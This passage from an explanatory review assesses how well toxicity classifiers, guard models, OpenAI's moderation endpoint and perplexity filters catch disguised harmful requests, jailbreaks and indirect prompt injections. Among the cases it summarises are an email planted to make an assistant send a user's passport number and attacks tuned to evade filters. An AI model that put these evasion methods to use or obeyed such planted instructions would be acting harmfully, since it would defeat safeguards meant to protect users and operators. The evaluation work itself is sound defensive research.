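| Malicious prompts | 205,000 | 1.37 | 3.77 | 93.62 |

Muhaimin and Mastorakis give Toxic-BERT's weighted average detection rate as 4.41 per cent, although their separate results give about 5.4 per cent. Either way, it missed about 19 in every 20 malicious prompts. The researchers attribute this largely to its training on openly toxic language.

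The word-count model is much simpler than Toxic-BERT but caught far more prompts in every dataset, which suggests that the choice of labels matters more here than the type of model. However, the word-count model caught only 12.31 per cent of the LLM-LAT prompts, so labels for malice are not enough if the training examples don't resemble the prompts a tool later receives.

The study didn't test for false positives, so it doesn't show how useful any of these filters would be in practice. Muhaimin and Mastorakis report that their own filter caught 98.71 per cent of the malicious prompts, but a program that flagged every prompt would have caught 100 per cent. Their filter flags any prompt containing one of 550 listed words, such as "bomb" or "terrorism", so it would probably also flag many harmless questions from history students. They compiled the list from ALERT, one of the five test sets,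 and this may have helped the filter reach 99.73 per cent on that set.

### How much difference does jargon make to guard models?

Jargon matters more for guard models, which developers train to recognise many kinds of harmful requests. *ExpGuard* retrained its model without the specialist examples, and F1 on the specialist prompts fell eight points, from 93.3 to 85.3 per cent, close to WildGuard's 84.4 per cent. A capable guard model can apparently recognise most of these requests from general knowledge.

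Four guard models, including WildGuard, all classified the same 61 per cent of the test prompts correctly. At least three of the four misclassified another 14 per cent. These prompts are probably the best place to look for harm that only a specialist would notice, although some may have doubtful labels.

The next table shows the errors behind some of the F1 scores, in per cent. The last column gives recall at the threshold where the tool flags 5 per cent of harmless prompts.

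| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 89.6 | 0.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 41.8 | 9.3 | 50.6 |
| WildGuard | 24.7 | 3.2 | 78.2 |
| ExpGuard | 10.5 | 2.4 | 91.3 |

ShieldGemma gave many of these requests higher scores than most harmless prompts, but its threshold was too high to flag them. Its F1 of 17.3 per cent therefore understates its ability to recognise them. Some of the failures of Detoxify and the moderation endpoints might have the same cause, but the team did not publish recall at a fixed false positive rate for those tools, so we can't tell from its results.

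A further experiment suggests that guard models sometimes react more to signs of trickery than to the harmful aim. The researchers applied automated jailbreak methods to specialist requests, and some guard models, including Llama Guard 3, flagged more of the altered requests than of the originals, which used ordinary professional wording. The researchers suspect that these models missed the harm in the original requests but noticed the strange structure that the jailbreaks added.

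General rankings of guard models can hide this weakness. Artificial Analysis, in a comparison produced with NVIDIA, ranks guard models and moderation services by their average F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. ToxicChat contains real users' prompts to a chatbot, while XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that a cautious model might refuse. According to the *ExpGuard* results, ShieldGemma averages 66.4 per cent on those three sets and the first version of Llama Guard 66.7 per cent, so a bank choosing between them on that average would have seen no meaningful difference. On the specialist prompts, however, ShieldGemma scored 17.3 per cent and Llama Guard 59.3 per cent.

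### How far can we trust the ExpGuard results?

GPT-4o wrote the specialist prompts, and the team asked it to keep openly harmful words out of some of them. This is a sensible way to test for disguised intent, but it removes the wording that toxicity classifiers rely on. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many harmful requests these tools would miss from a bank's real customers, some of whom will use openly harmful words.

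ExpGuard's training data includes real chat prompts, but its developers used labels from OpenAI's moderation endpoint to divide them into harmful and harmless pools before sampling. Any disguised requests that the endpoint missed would have started in the harmless pool.

The harmless test prompts may also be easier than real ones. The published examples include textbook questions, such as what a perjury trap is in American criminal law. A compliance officer might ask how criminals hide money from a bank's monitoring system, and that question is much harder to tell apart from a harmful request. ExpGuard's false positive rate of 2.4 per cent could be higher for people in such jobs. Even at 2.4 per cent, only about 27 per cent of its flags would be correct if one prompt in a hundred were harmful.

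Human experts checked only the financial labels. Three bank employees reviewed each item, and their labels agreed closely with the language models' labels, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts. But the employees could see the models' label while choosing their own, which may have influenced them, and they had co-written the paper. The team takes the high agreement as evidence that the medical and legal labels are reliable too. That is plausible, but the three models may label financial items accurately and still make the same mistakes on medical ones.

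Some of the published labels are debatable:

- **Arbitrage betting.** The dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful. This means betting on every outcome with different bookmakers when their odds guarantee a profit. The team's explanation concedes that it is not always illegal, although many betting platforms forbid it.
- **Latency arbitrage.** Two of the three labelling models considered an answer about profiting from delays in currency prices harmless, while the third called it fraud. The majority rule would make this answer harmless, even though it resembles the betting example.
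- **Contract terms.** A question about changing a contract to disadvantage the other party counts as harmful. Lawyers negotiate terms that favour their own clients all the time.
- **Legal loopholes.** The dataset labels an answer unsafe although its main advice is to consult a criminal defence lawyer.

The bank employees used a narrower standard than the 13 harm categories, marking a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour or a way round the law. By that standard, the arbitrage betting question should probably have been labelled safe, and an expert review of the medical and legal prompts might reverse other labels.

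These disputes can't explain the near-zero scores. Even if a third of the harmful labels were wrong, Detoxify would have caught at most three of about 850 harmful prompts, or 0.35 per cent. The disputes could affect the comparison between WildGuard and ExpGuard, whose scores are only nine points apart.

ExpGuard also had an advantage in that comparison, because its training prompts came from the same process as the test prompts. Besides learning what financial terms mean, it may have learned how GPT-4o tends to phrase harmful requests about finance. On six public sets of prompts, its average F1 was 85.7 per cent, against 84.2 per cent for WildGuard. An independent test using requests written by practitioners would show how much of its lead on specialist language remains.

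The paper doesn't specify the version or thresholds behind the score for OpenAI's endpoint, and it cites a description of the endpoint from 2023. The OpenAI test data released with that description has eight categories, none of which covers advice on illicit acts, which today's endpoint checks for. If the team used a version without that category, its result is weak evidence of how the current endpoint would handle a request for help with fraud.

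### When attackers and defenders use the same words

Vocabulary is an even harder problem in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders often need to discuss the same flaw in the same terms. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots, found both defensive requests, such as checking whether a web address is safe, and offensive ones, such as writing malicious code. One user may want a model to polish a phishing email, while another wants a reply that will waste a scammer's time. The researchers argue that developers should measure missed attacks and wrongly refused defenders together, because reducing only one increases the other.

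A security engineer may want a working demonstration of a software flaw to check a repair, and a criminal may want the same demonstration to break in, so tools that recognize the technical vocabulary won't always distinguish the two.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) deals with this partly by separating requests according to what the answer would enable the user to do. It takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software projects and divides each into three phases, making 1,290 in all:

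- A **security analysis** explains the flaw, its cause and the part of the program it affects.
- A **proof of concept** shows that the flaw is real, for instance by making the program crash under test conditions.
- An **exploit** turns the flaw into something an attacker could use.

All three may mention the same program, function and type of error. Even the names of the phases are unreliable clues, because public code collections often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

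*CyberDualEval* measures how language models handle these requests, not how often a toxicity classifier or moderation endpoint would flag them. The ExpGuard test doesn't measure this either, because it covers only finance, medicine and law. Detoxify would probably miss most requests for exploits, but this prediction is based on its training, not on a test.

Word lists can also produce false positives. Muhaimin and Mastorakis measured resistance to jailbreaks with a score that falls when words such as "exploit" and "bypass" appear in the prompt or the response. The score would fall if an engineer asked how to stop attackers from bypassing a login check and received a good answer, just as it would for an attacker.

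## What do moderation endpoints classify, and how well do they detect disguised requests?

A moderation endpoint scores text against a provider's list of unwanted content. It can miss a harmful request because the list has no category for the harm or because the model misclassifies text that a category covers. In the first case, the low score is correct, and only adding a category would help. The two causes are easy to confuse in test results for OpenAI's endpoint, which had no category for advice on illicit acts until September 2024.

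### How OpenAI built its endpoint

OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint in August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a free service that checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm, all of which OpenAI's content policy prohibited. The same team described the design in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022).

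The team's taxonomy has five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The model scores a text for each of these and for three severe kinds: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. None of the eight scores covers fraud, hacking or advice on making weapons. Under the taxonomy, annotators should also leave some sensitive texts unflagged, such as sex education material or hate speech quoted for commentary.

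Harmful texts are rare in the traffic to OpenAI's models. In a random sample, 3.4 per cent of texts fitted any of the categories and only 0.09 per cent fitted self-harm, so annotators would have had to read about 1,100 texts to find one example of self-harm. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the texts that people label next:

1. A program draws a large random sample of traffic, masks personal information and scores each text with the latest model.
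2. It selects some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Annotators label the selected texts, and the team adds them to the training data and trains the model again.

In each round of a three-round experiment, the program chose about 2,000 texts from 500,000. About 40 per cent of the chosen texts fitted a category, and each category was 10 to 22 times as common among them as in a random sample.

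This method is good at finding more of what the model already partly detects, but it is less likely to find disguised intent. If the current model gives a polite harmful request a score near zero, the program will not select it for a high score or for uncertainty. The request can enter the training data only through the random selection, where such texts are scarce. The label audits can miss similar texts. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50 per cent. Neither group would include a harmful text that the annotator had labelled harmless and the model had given a low score. Markov and colleagues did not measure how many texts they missed in this way.

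To find out what produced high scores, the team used a program that removed pieces of text from training examples for as long as the model's score stayed above 0.8. The average example shrank from about 722 characters to about 16, and the team estimated that 97 per cent of the remaining fragments were unsafe. A high score therefore usually depended on a short triggering cue, which is an openly negative or sensitive word or phrase that tends to set off a safety mechanism. Because the experiment started from texts with high scores, it doesn't directly show how the model scores harmful texts without such a cue.

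The type of training text also made a large difference. The scores below are AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful texts in the test. For self-harm in real traffic, a model trained only on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

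Label definitions also affected the scores. On texts labelled according to OpenAI's taxonomy, the endpoint's model detected hate better than Perspective did (0.797 against 0.691). On Jigsaw's comments, Perspective detected toxicity better (0.977 against 0.930), although OpenAI's taxonomy has no exact equivalent of that label. Markov and colleagues conclude that a classifier's training categories need to match its intended use.

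### What the 2024 model added

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the omni-moderation model. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it builds on the language model GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and has two new categories. "Illicit" covers advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and "illicit/violent" covers the same when violence is involved. OpenAI also calibrated the scores to better represent the probability that a text violates the policy. In OpenAI's own test of 40 languages, the new model's results were 42 per cent better overall than the previous model's.

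The current documentation lists 13 categories. Six are broad: harassment, hate, illicit, self-harm, sexual and violence. The other seven cover narrower cases, such as threatening harassment and instructions for self-harm. For each category, the endpoint also reports whether the score applies to the text, the image or both. Several categories, including illicit, apply only to text. An image sent alone gets a score of 0 in those categories because the model did not check it for them.

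Despite OpenAI's plan to upgrade the underlying model continuously, its *omni-moderation* page lists only one dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A test of "omni-moderation" therefore almost certainly used that version. Tests that name only "OpenAI's moderation endpoint" are harder to interpret. According to a note in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the endpoint returned an illicit score only if the developer explicitly requested omni-moderation-latest. If so, researchers who relied on the default could have tested the endpoint after September 2024 without its most relevant category.

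OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each category:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | 0.725 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |

The illicit category has the lowest score of the six broad categories. Illicit advice might be harder for the model to detect, but AUPRC also depends on how common each category is in the test, so the comparison is only rough. OpenAI ran these evaluations in 2024. The document links to the public test set from 2022, which has no label for illicit advice, and gives no source for that category's texts.

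### Which harmful requests have a category?

The table compares five kinds of harmful request with OpenAI's published definitions. It is an interpretation of those definitions, and OpenAI's annotators may work from more detailed rules.

| Request for help with | Categories in 2022 | Current categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | None | Illicit |
| Breaking into computers | None | Illicit |
| Planning harassment | Harassment | Harassment, if the text contains or promotes harassing language; illicit, if the plan is a crime |
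| Self-harm | Self-harm, if the text supports it or describes it graphically | Self-harm, with separate scores for stated intent and for instructions |
| Making or obtaining a weapon | None, unless the text threatens or supports violence | Illicit/violent |

The new categories filled the most obvious gaps, but the definition of harassment seems to have narrowed. The 2022 definition included content that might make harassment more likely, although OpenAI was still working on that category and did not offer its score at launch. The current definition is about harassing language. A polite request for help planning a campaign against a former colleague may contain none, so it fits the older definition better.

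It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI's definition of illicit content covers requests. The definition refers to content that "gives advice or instruction", which describes a chatbot's answer better than a user's question, but OpenAI's example, "how to shoplift", suggests that questions count too. The request for a note that would keep auditors from asking about missing money is harder to classify, because the user wants a finished piece of writing, not advice. A reasonable annotator could label it illicit or leave it unflagged.

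Other hosted services have similar lists of categories. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the filters on three major cloud platforms. They cover hate speech, harassment, violence, explicit sexual content, self-harm and other policy violations, and separate filters detect attempts to override the system's instructions. Microsoft also offers a detector for such attempts, Prompt Shield, alongside the moderation endpoint in Azure AI Content Safety. These detectors are designed to catch attempts to manipulate the chatbot, so they don't address a request from an embezzler who simply asks for help.

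A missing category may explain many of the endpoint's misses in the ExpGuard test, but not the hateful statements it missed in Hartmann's audit, because hate has been a category from the beginning.

### How often does omni-moderation miss harmful medical queries?

A test in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how the current categories work on disguised requests. It used 1,100 harmful medical queries, 110 in each of ten areas, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose, drug-assisted sexual assault and chemical or biological weapons. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical training removed or rewrote the implausible and overly explicit ones. About 40 per cent of the queries have a professional or forensic framing, and the rest are direct requests or use role-play or fiction. The control set was 1,000 harmless questions from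 American medical licensing exams.

They ran both sets through omni-moderation and three guard models. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's published counts, because its reported percentages for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma do not match them.

| Tool | Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | Exam questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |
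| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) |

Nearly all of the ten areas fit OpenAI's published categories for illicit acts, violence or self-harm, so most of the endpoint's 594 misses were probably errors by the model.

Professional framing can't explain all of the misses. Even if the endpoint had missed all of the roughly 440 professionally framed queries, it would also have missed about 154 of the roughly 660 direct or fictional ones. It also missed at least 44 per cent of the 901 queries that Li and colleagues rated as high or critical risk (395 queries, if it missed all 199 of the others).

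The endpoint blocked very few harmless questions, which was its great advantage. At these rates, if one query in a hundred were harmful, about 70 per cent of the endpoint's flags would be correct, compared with about 12 per cent of Llama Guard's. A hospital that sent every flag to a reviewer might reasonably prefer the endpoint, provided it knew that the endpoint missed harmful questions. However, two false positives are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and exam questions are an easy control. Questions from doctors trying to prevent dangerous drug combinations would be a harder control.

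The harmful queries may also be fairly easy to recognise. ShieldGemma missed about nine in ten of the harmful prompts in the ExpGuard test but only one in twenty here, though different model sizes and settings might explain some of the difference. Several of the queries that Li and colleagues publish state a harmful aim openly, so omni-moderation might do worse on requests that reveal less.

### What did tests on chatbot failures and jailbreaks find?

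Moderation endpoints also check a chatbot's answers, and real incidents are a useful test of that. *ToxicChat* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) annotated conversations between real users and an open-source chatbot. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked specifically for conversations that had gone wrong. The team, from Giskard AI, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents, found 68 with a usable record of the conversation, and wrote a safe version of each by correcting the chatbot's answers.

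| Tool | Unsafe conversations flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 29 | 19 |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shield | 33 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 61 | 5 |

The table gives counts because the false positive rates in the paper are misleading. Le Jeune and colleagues appear to have divided the false alarms by all flagged conversations instead of by all safe ones. They report 39.58 per cent for Mistral's service, but 19 false alarms in 68 safe conversations is about 28 per cent.

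OpenAI's endpoint caught only 12 per cent of the unsafe conversations, but this is weak evidence about disguised intent. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, for which the endpoint has no category, and users deliberately caused only 15 per cent of them. The paper doesn't specify the endpoint's version. GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions included RealHarm's list of hazards and it could read the whole conversation. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

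Unit 42 tested the input filters on the three cloud platforms in its study before 10 March 2025, using the strictest settings. Its 123 malicious prompts, all of which had previously worked, came from a public collection of jailbreaks. The 1,000 harmless prompts included maths problems, general knowledge questions and requests to review code.

| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 |
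|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless ones. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions. The balance between detection and false alarms under strict settings therefore varied between platforms, and a developer would need to test a filter on the traffic it will screen.

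The study has limits. Palo Alto Networks sells competing protection and promotes it in the report. Unit 42 did not name the platforms or the versions of their filters, so others cannot repeat the test. The report lists 51 missed prompts for Platform 1, although blocking 65 of 123 would leave 58. The detection rates of over 90 per cent apply to known jailbreaks, which often have an unusual structure, so we should not expect the same rates for a plainly worded request from an embezzler.

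### Does OpenAI's defence answer the criticism?

OpenAI presents the endpoint as a check against its content policy and says developers should combine it with other safeguards. Markov and colleagues write that there is "no silver bullet for content moderation". OpenAI's announcement of the 2024 model cites ElevenLabs, an audio company that uses the endpoint alongside its own tools.

OpenAI did not claim that its 2022 model would detect fraud requests, so it is unfair to blame the model for passing them. But a developer who installed the endpoint expecting it to stop anything harmful is still exposed to such requests. OpenAI also did not claim that the model would detect malicious intent when the wording doesn't reveal it. In *How to Determine Malicious Intent Using the Moderation API?*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gives the example of a message asking the writer's mother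 for an urgent money transfer.

But the defence doesn't excuse most of the misses on medical queries, because OpenAI chose to include illicit acts, violence and self-harm in its policy. It doesn't excuse the misses on hateful statements without slurs either, because the policy also covers hate. OpenAI can still be criticised, too, because its information for developers contains no recall or false positive rate for the yes-or-no flag, so developers can't use it to estimate how many harmful requests the flag will miss.

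Whether other safeguards make up for a filter's misses depends on the chatbot. In Unit 42's test, the language model behind the platforms refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts without a filter. Among the chatbots that Li and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6 per cent of the 1,100 harmful medical queries, or about 18, so a filter had little left to prevent. UltraMedical, a version with further medical training, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 per cent, or about 673. Omni-moderation blocked 506 of the queries. Even if UltraMedical would have answered all 506 unsafely, at least 167 unsafe answers would still get through if a developer used Omni-moderation to check only the queries.

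Screening the training data may not prevent this kind of deterioration either. Li and colleagues cite research, including work by Qi and colleagues, which found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are not overtly malicious. A filter that checks each example separately could therefore pass them all.

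## What does a perplexity filter measure, and why do fluent requests pass it?

A perplexity filter measures only how improbable a text's wording is according to a language model, so it can detect harmful texts only if their wording is unusual. Toxicity classifiers and moderation endpoints learn from texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, but a perplexity filter needs no such labels.

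### How to calculate perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", it will give "mat" a much higher probability than "parliament". To score a finished text, the filter takes the probability of each token that actually appears in it. For a text of t tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t)

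Suppose that a text has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2:

1. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are −1.609, −2.303, −1.386 and −1.609.
2. They add up to −6.908, so their average is −1.727.
3. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives e^1.727, or about 5.6.

A perplexity of 5.6 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

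### Whole texts and windows

Because the formula takes an average, a long ordinary passage can offset a short strange one. In a prompt of 100 tokens, for example, 80 ordinary tokens might have a perplexity of 20 and 20 tokens of gibberish a perplexity of 5,000. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln 20 + 0.2 × ln 5,000, or about 4.1, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of e^4.1, or about 60, and would pass a filter with a threshold of 1,000.

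A windowed filter, which scores the text in short pieces, would flag the prompt. With ten-token pieces, the gibberish would fill at least one piece, which would score 5,000.

A long harmless text, however, has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless ten-token pieces exceeds the threshold. A 500-token email contains 50 such pieces, so it has about a 5 per cent chance of being flagged if the pieces are independent.

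*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further by looking for individual low-probability tokens, taking their context into account. This could show a reviewer which part of a prompt is odd. But it still targets machine-optimised strings, so it has the same difficulty with a request in which no token is odd.

### Why did researchers propose the filter?

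In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method for generating adversarial suffixes automatically. Some suffixes that worked on one model also worked on others. Most looked like a jumble of words, punctuation and fragments of code, so they seemed easy to detect.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used this method to generate 1,407 prompts and scored them with GPT-2, an older open language model. Nearly 90 per cent had a perplexity above 1,000. The only prompts below 200 ended in a row of exclamation marks, the placeholder the program starts with. These scored below 18 because a repeated character is easy to predict, even though it means nothing. The researchers set them aside because nobody had shown that they worked as attacks.

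They also collected about 175,000 harmless prompts and looked for the perplexity threshold that best separated the two groups, using the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The best threshold was about 1,000.

Some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas an attack is fairly long because it contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a second classifier that used both prompt length and perplexity. The table shows the F2 scores on the test set in per cent.

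| Method | All attacks | Machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| Perplexity and length together | 94.2 | 99.1 |

The classifier that used length caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 of the other attacks, which were jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

Jain and colleagues tested the filter on five chatbots, using each chatbot to calculate the perplexity of its own prompts. Both the whole-text and windowed versions caught practically every prompt with an optimised suffix. The only published pass rate above zero was 1 per cent, for the whole-text filter with ChatGLM.

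In the next test, the attacker knew about the filter and optimised the suffix for low perplexity too. The attack program struggled to lower perplexity while keeping the suffix effective. When the suffixes almost always passed the whole-text filter, the windowed filter still caught about 80 per cent of them, and the attack worked hardly better than a request with no suffix. A variation of the attack did better, with 32 per cent passing the windowed filter and an average success rate of 52 per cent.

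Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's resilience to the limits of the optimisers then available. Attackers have since found other ways to write fluent prompts. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), many jailbreak methods now aim for fluent text, and perplexity has in effect become a constraint that attacks must satisfy. The filter is still useful because it forces attackers to give up gibberish, but an ordinary sentence asking for help with a fraud passes because it is already fluent.

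### Why does a fluent harmful request pass?

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request in the collection was guaranteed to pass. This was a reasonable choice for an experiment about suffixes, but it means that a filter that detects suffixes almost perfectly would stop a request for help with a crime if it carried a suffix and pass the same request without one.

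A chatbot might well refuse the bare request, and then the filter is useful because it removes the suffix attack. The filter adds no protection if the chatbot would answer the bare request anyway, as it may when the request sounds like routine office work.

Fluent harmful requests can pass because the language model predicts which words tend to follow one another, and harmless texts often contain similar sequences of words. An accountant, a journalist or a crime novelist may write about auditors and missing money. The request for a note that would keep the auditors from asking about missing money is good English on a familiar subject, so we expect it to get a low perplexity score.

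Changing the aim of a request may also change very few tokens. Two 20-token requests might differ in a single word, with one asking how to help the auditors and the other how to mislead them. If the model gives "help" a probability of 0.05 and "mislead" a probability of 0.02, and all the other probabilities are the same, the perplexity of the second request is only 2.5^(1/20), or about 1.05, times that of the first. If "mislead" were the more probable word in that position, the second request would have the lower perplexity.

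*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a real example with GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The second sentence means the opposite of the first, while the third only adds a typing error. At a threshold of 1,000, which worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, a filter would flag only the third. A single token has an unusually large effect in sentences this short, but the example shows that perplexity can differ greatly between sentences with the same meaning.

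The 79 handwritten jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's study, meant to get around GPT-4's safeguards, failed to stand out for the same reason. Their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts, and they lay among the harmless prompts on a plot of perplexity against length. NVIDIA's check for long, fluent prompts is designed for this kind of jailbreak, but it caught less than a third in NVIDIA's test. It is even less suited to an embezzler's request, which may be only one sentence long.

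### What did Google's tests on Gemini find?

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tested the filter on harmful instructions hidden in material that an assistant retrieves. The user makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of an email. The email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker, and the filter checks the email before the assistant acts on it.

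The team generated the instructions with three automated methods. Beam Search adds a string of unreadable tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce instructions in ordinary language. The team first tested early versions of Gemini 1.5, with the filter's threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless emails. It later tested Gemini 2.0 with instructions planted in calendar entries and a filter set to the same false positive rate. The table gives all results in per cent.

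| Attack method | Kind of text | Attacks detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best attack's success without the filter, Gemini 2.0 | Best attack's success with the filter, Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 68.75 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0 | 96.8 | 65.4 |
| TAP | Readable | 0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro fit the explanation above. The filter detected 68.75 per cent of the unreadable attacks and none of the readable ones. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, it detected 75 per cent of the Beam Search attacks and no Actor Critic attacks. In further tests, windows of 20 tokens worked best, detecting about 90 per cent of unreadable attacks at the same false positive rate. These percentages may be based on few attacks, since 68.75 per cent is exactly 11 out of 16.

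For the Gemini 2.0 results, the team generated several attacks with each method, tried each one on many conversations and reported only the most successful. The best unreadable attack succeeded almost every time, but a filter could catch nine out of ten unreadable attacks and still do very poorly on this measure if the tenth passed and worked well. This measure is more relevant for defending against a patient attacker, who can generate many attacks and send only the best, while the detection rate is more relevant for an attacker who sends the first one generated.

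The filter did seem to help against Actor Critic, although that method writes readable text. The method's best attack succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time with the filter and 96.8 per cent without it. The filter may have caught the strongest attacks, or the attacks may have been weaker in this test because the search that produces them partly depends on chance. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

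The team also let the attack methods optimise against the filter. Actor Critic's best success rate rose to 75.0 per cent, but Beam Search fell to 68.0 per cent and TAP to 62.4 per cent. The team suspects that a defence can give the attack program a poor signal to optimise, so that it does worse than a program that ignores the defence. An attacker can avoid these drops by using the attacks made without the filter.

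One argument for the filter is that it uses little computation. A language model already calculates token probabilities when it processes a text, so the team expects that a well-designed filter might add none. A developer could reasonably keep such a filter to catch unreadable attacks while assuming that it offers no protection against readable ones.

### What did the 2026 audit find?

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) provides the most direct test on fluent attacks. It audits six defences, including a monitor for whole conversations, on language models that people can run on their own computers. It tests the perplexity filter with 100 jailbreak prompts, six models and five thresholds, for a total of 3,000 records. The researchers took prompts from more than 40 public sources and wrote some themselves. Many of the prompts used role-play or a hypothetical scenario.

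The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, although the model gave a harmful answer in 346 of them (11.5 per cent). Before looking at the data, the researchers had predicted that the filter would flag almost none of these prompts at any threshold.

However, the number of records makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The records come from applying five thresholds to the same 100 prompts and six models, and a prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on which chatbot answers it if the same model does all the scoring. The finding is then closer to no detections in 100 prompts than in 3,000. If those prompts were a random sample, the true detection rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for 3,000 independent prompts.

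The choice of prompts also partly explains the result. Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt with perplexity in the range of ordinary text and no short part that carries the attack. A perplexity filter can't catch such a prompt without also flagging ordinary text. So the audit is better evidence that these prompts circulate publicly and still work on some models than it is evidence that most harmful prompts fit the definition.

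Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56. With the filter in place, those two models still gave nearly all the harmful answers, so whether a prompt that passed the filter did harm depended mainly on which model received it.

The hardest part of the audit to interpret is a "token-ratio" step, which filtered out 803 records (27 per cent) although none of them had a perplexity score above the threshold. The paper does not explain how this step works or why its results don't count as detections. If it is part of the filter, then the filter stopped those records and the headline figure of zero is misleading. If it is a separate tool, we would need to know how many harmless prompts it also removes.

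The thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 are also unclear. They can hardly be perplexities on GPT-2's scale, where "This film is good" scores 136.60. They may be multiples of some baseline, but the description of the experiment gives no baseline and does not name the scoring model, so we cannot compare them with the threshold of 1,000 in Alon and Kamfonas's study.

The success rates also changed, although a filter that never fires should leave them the same. Gemma 4 refused every prompt without a defence but gave harmful answers in 5 per cent of the records with the filter, while Phi-4's rate fell from 24 to 11 per cent. The researchers may have generated new answers, which vary by chance, or the token-ratio step may have affected the results.

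An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, decided which answers were harmful, and three people checked some of its decisions. Errors by the judge would change the figure of 346, but there would still be no detections. The paper is also a preprint.

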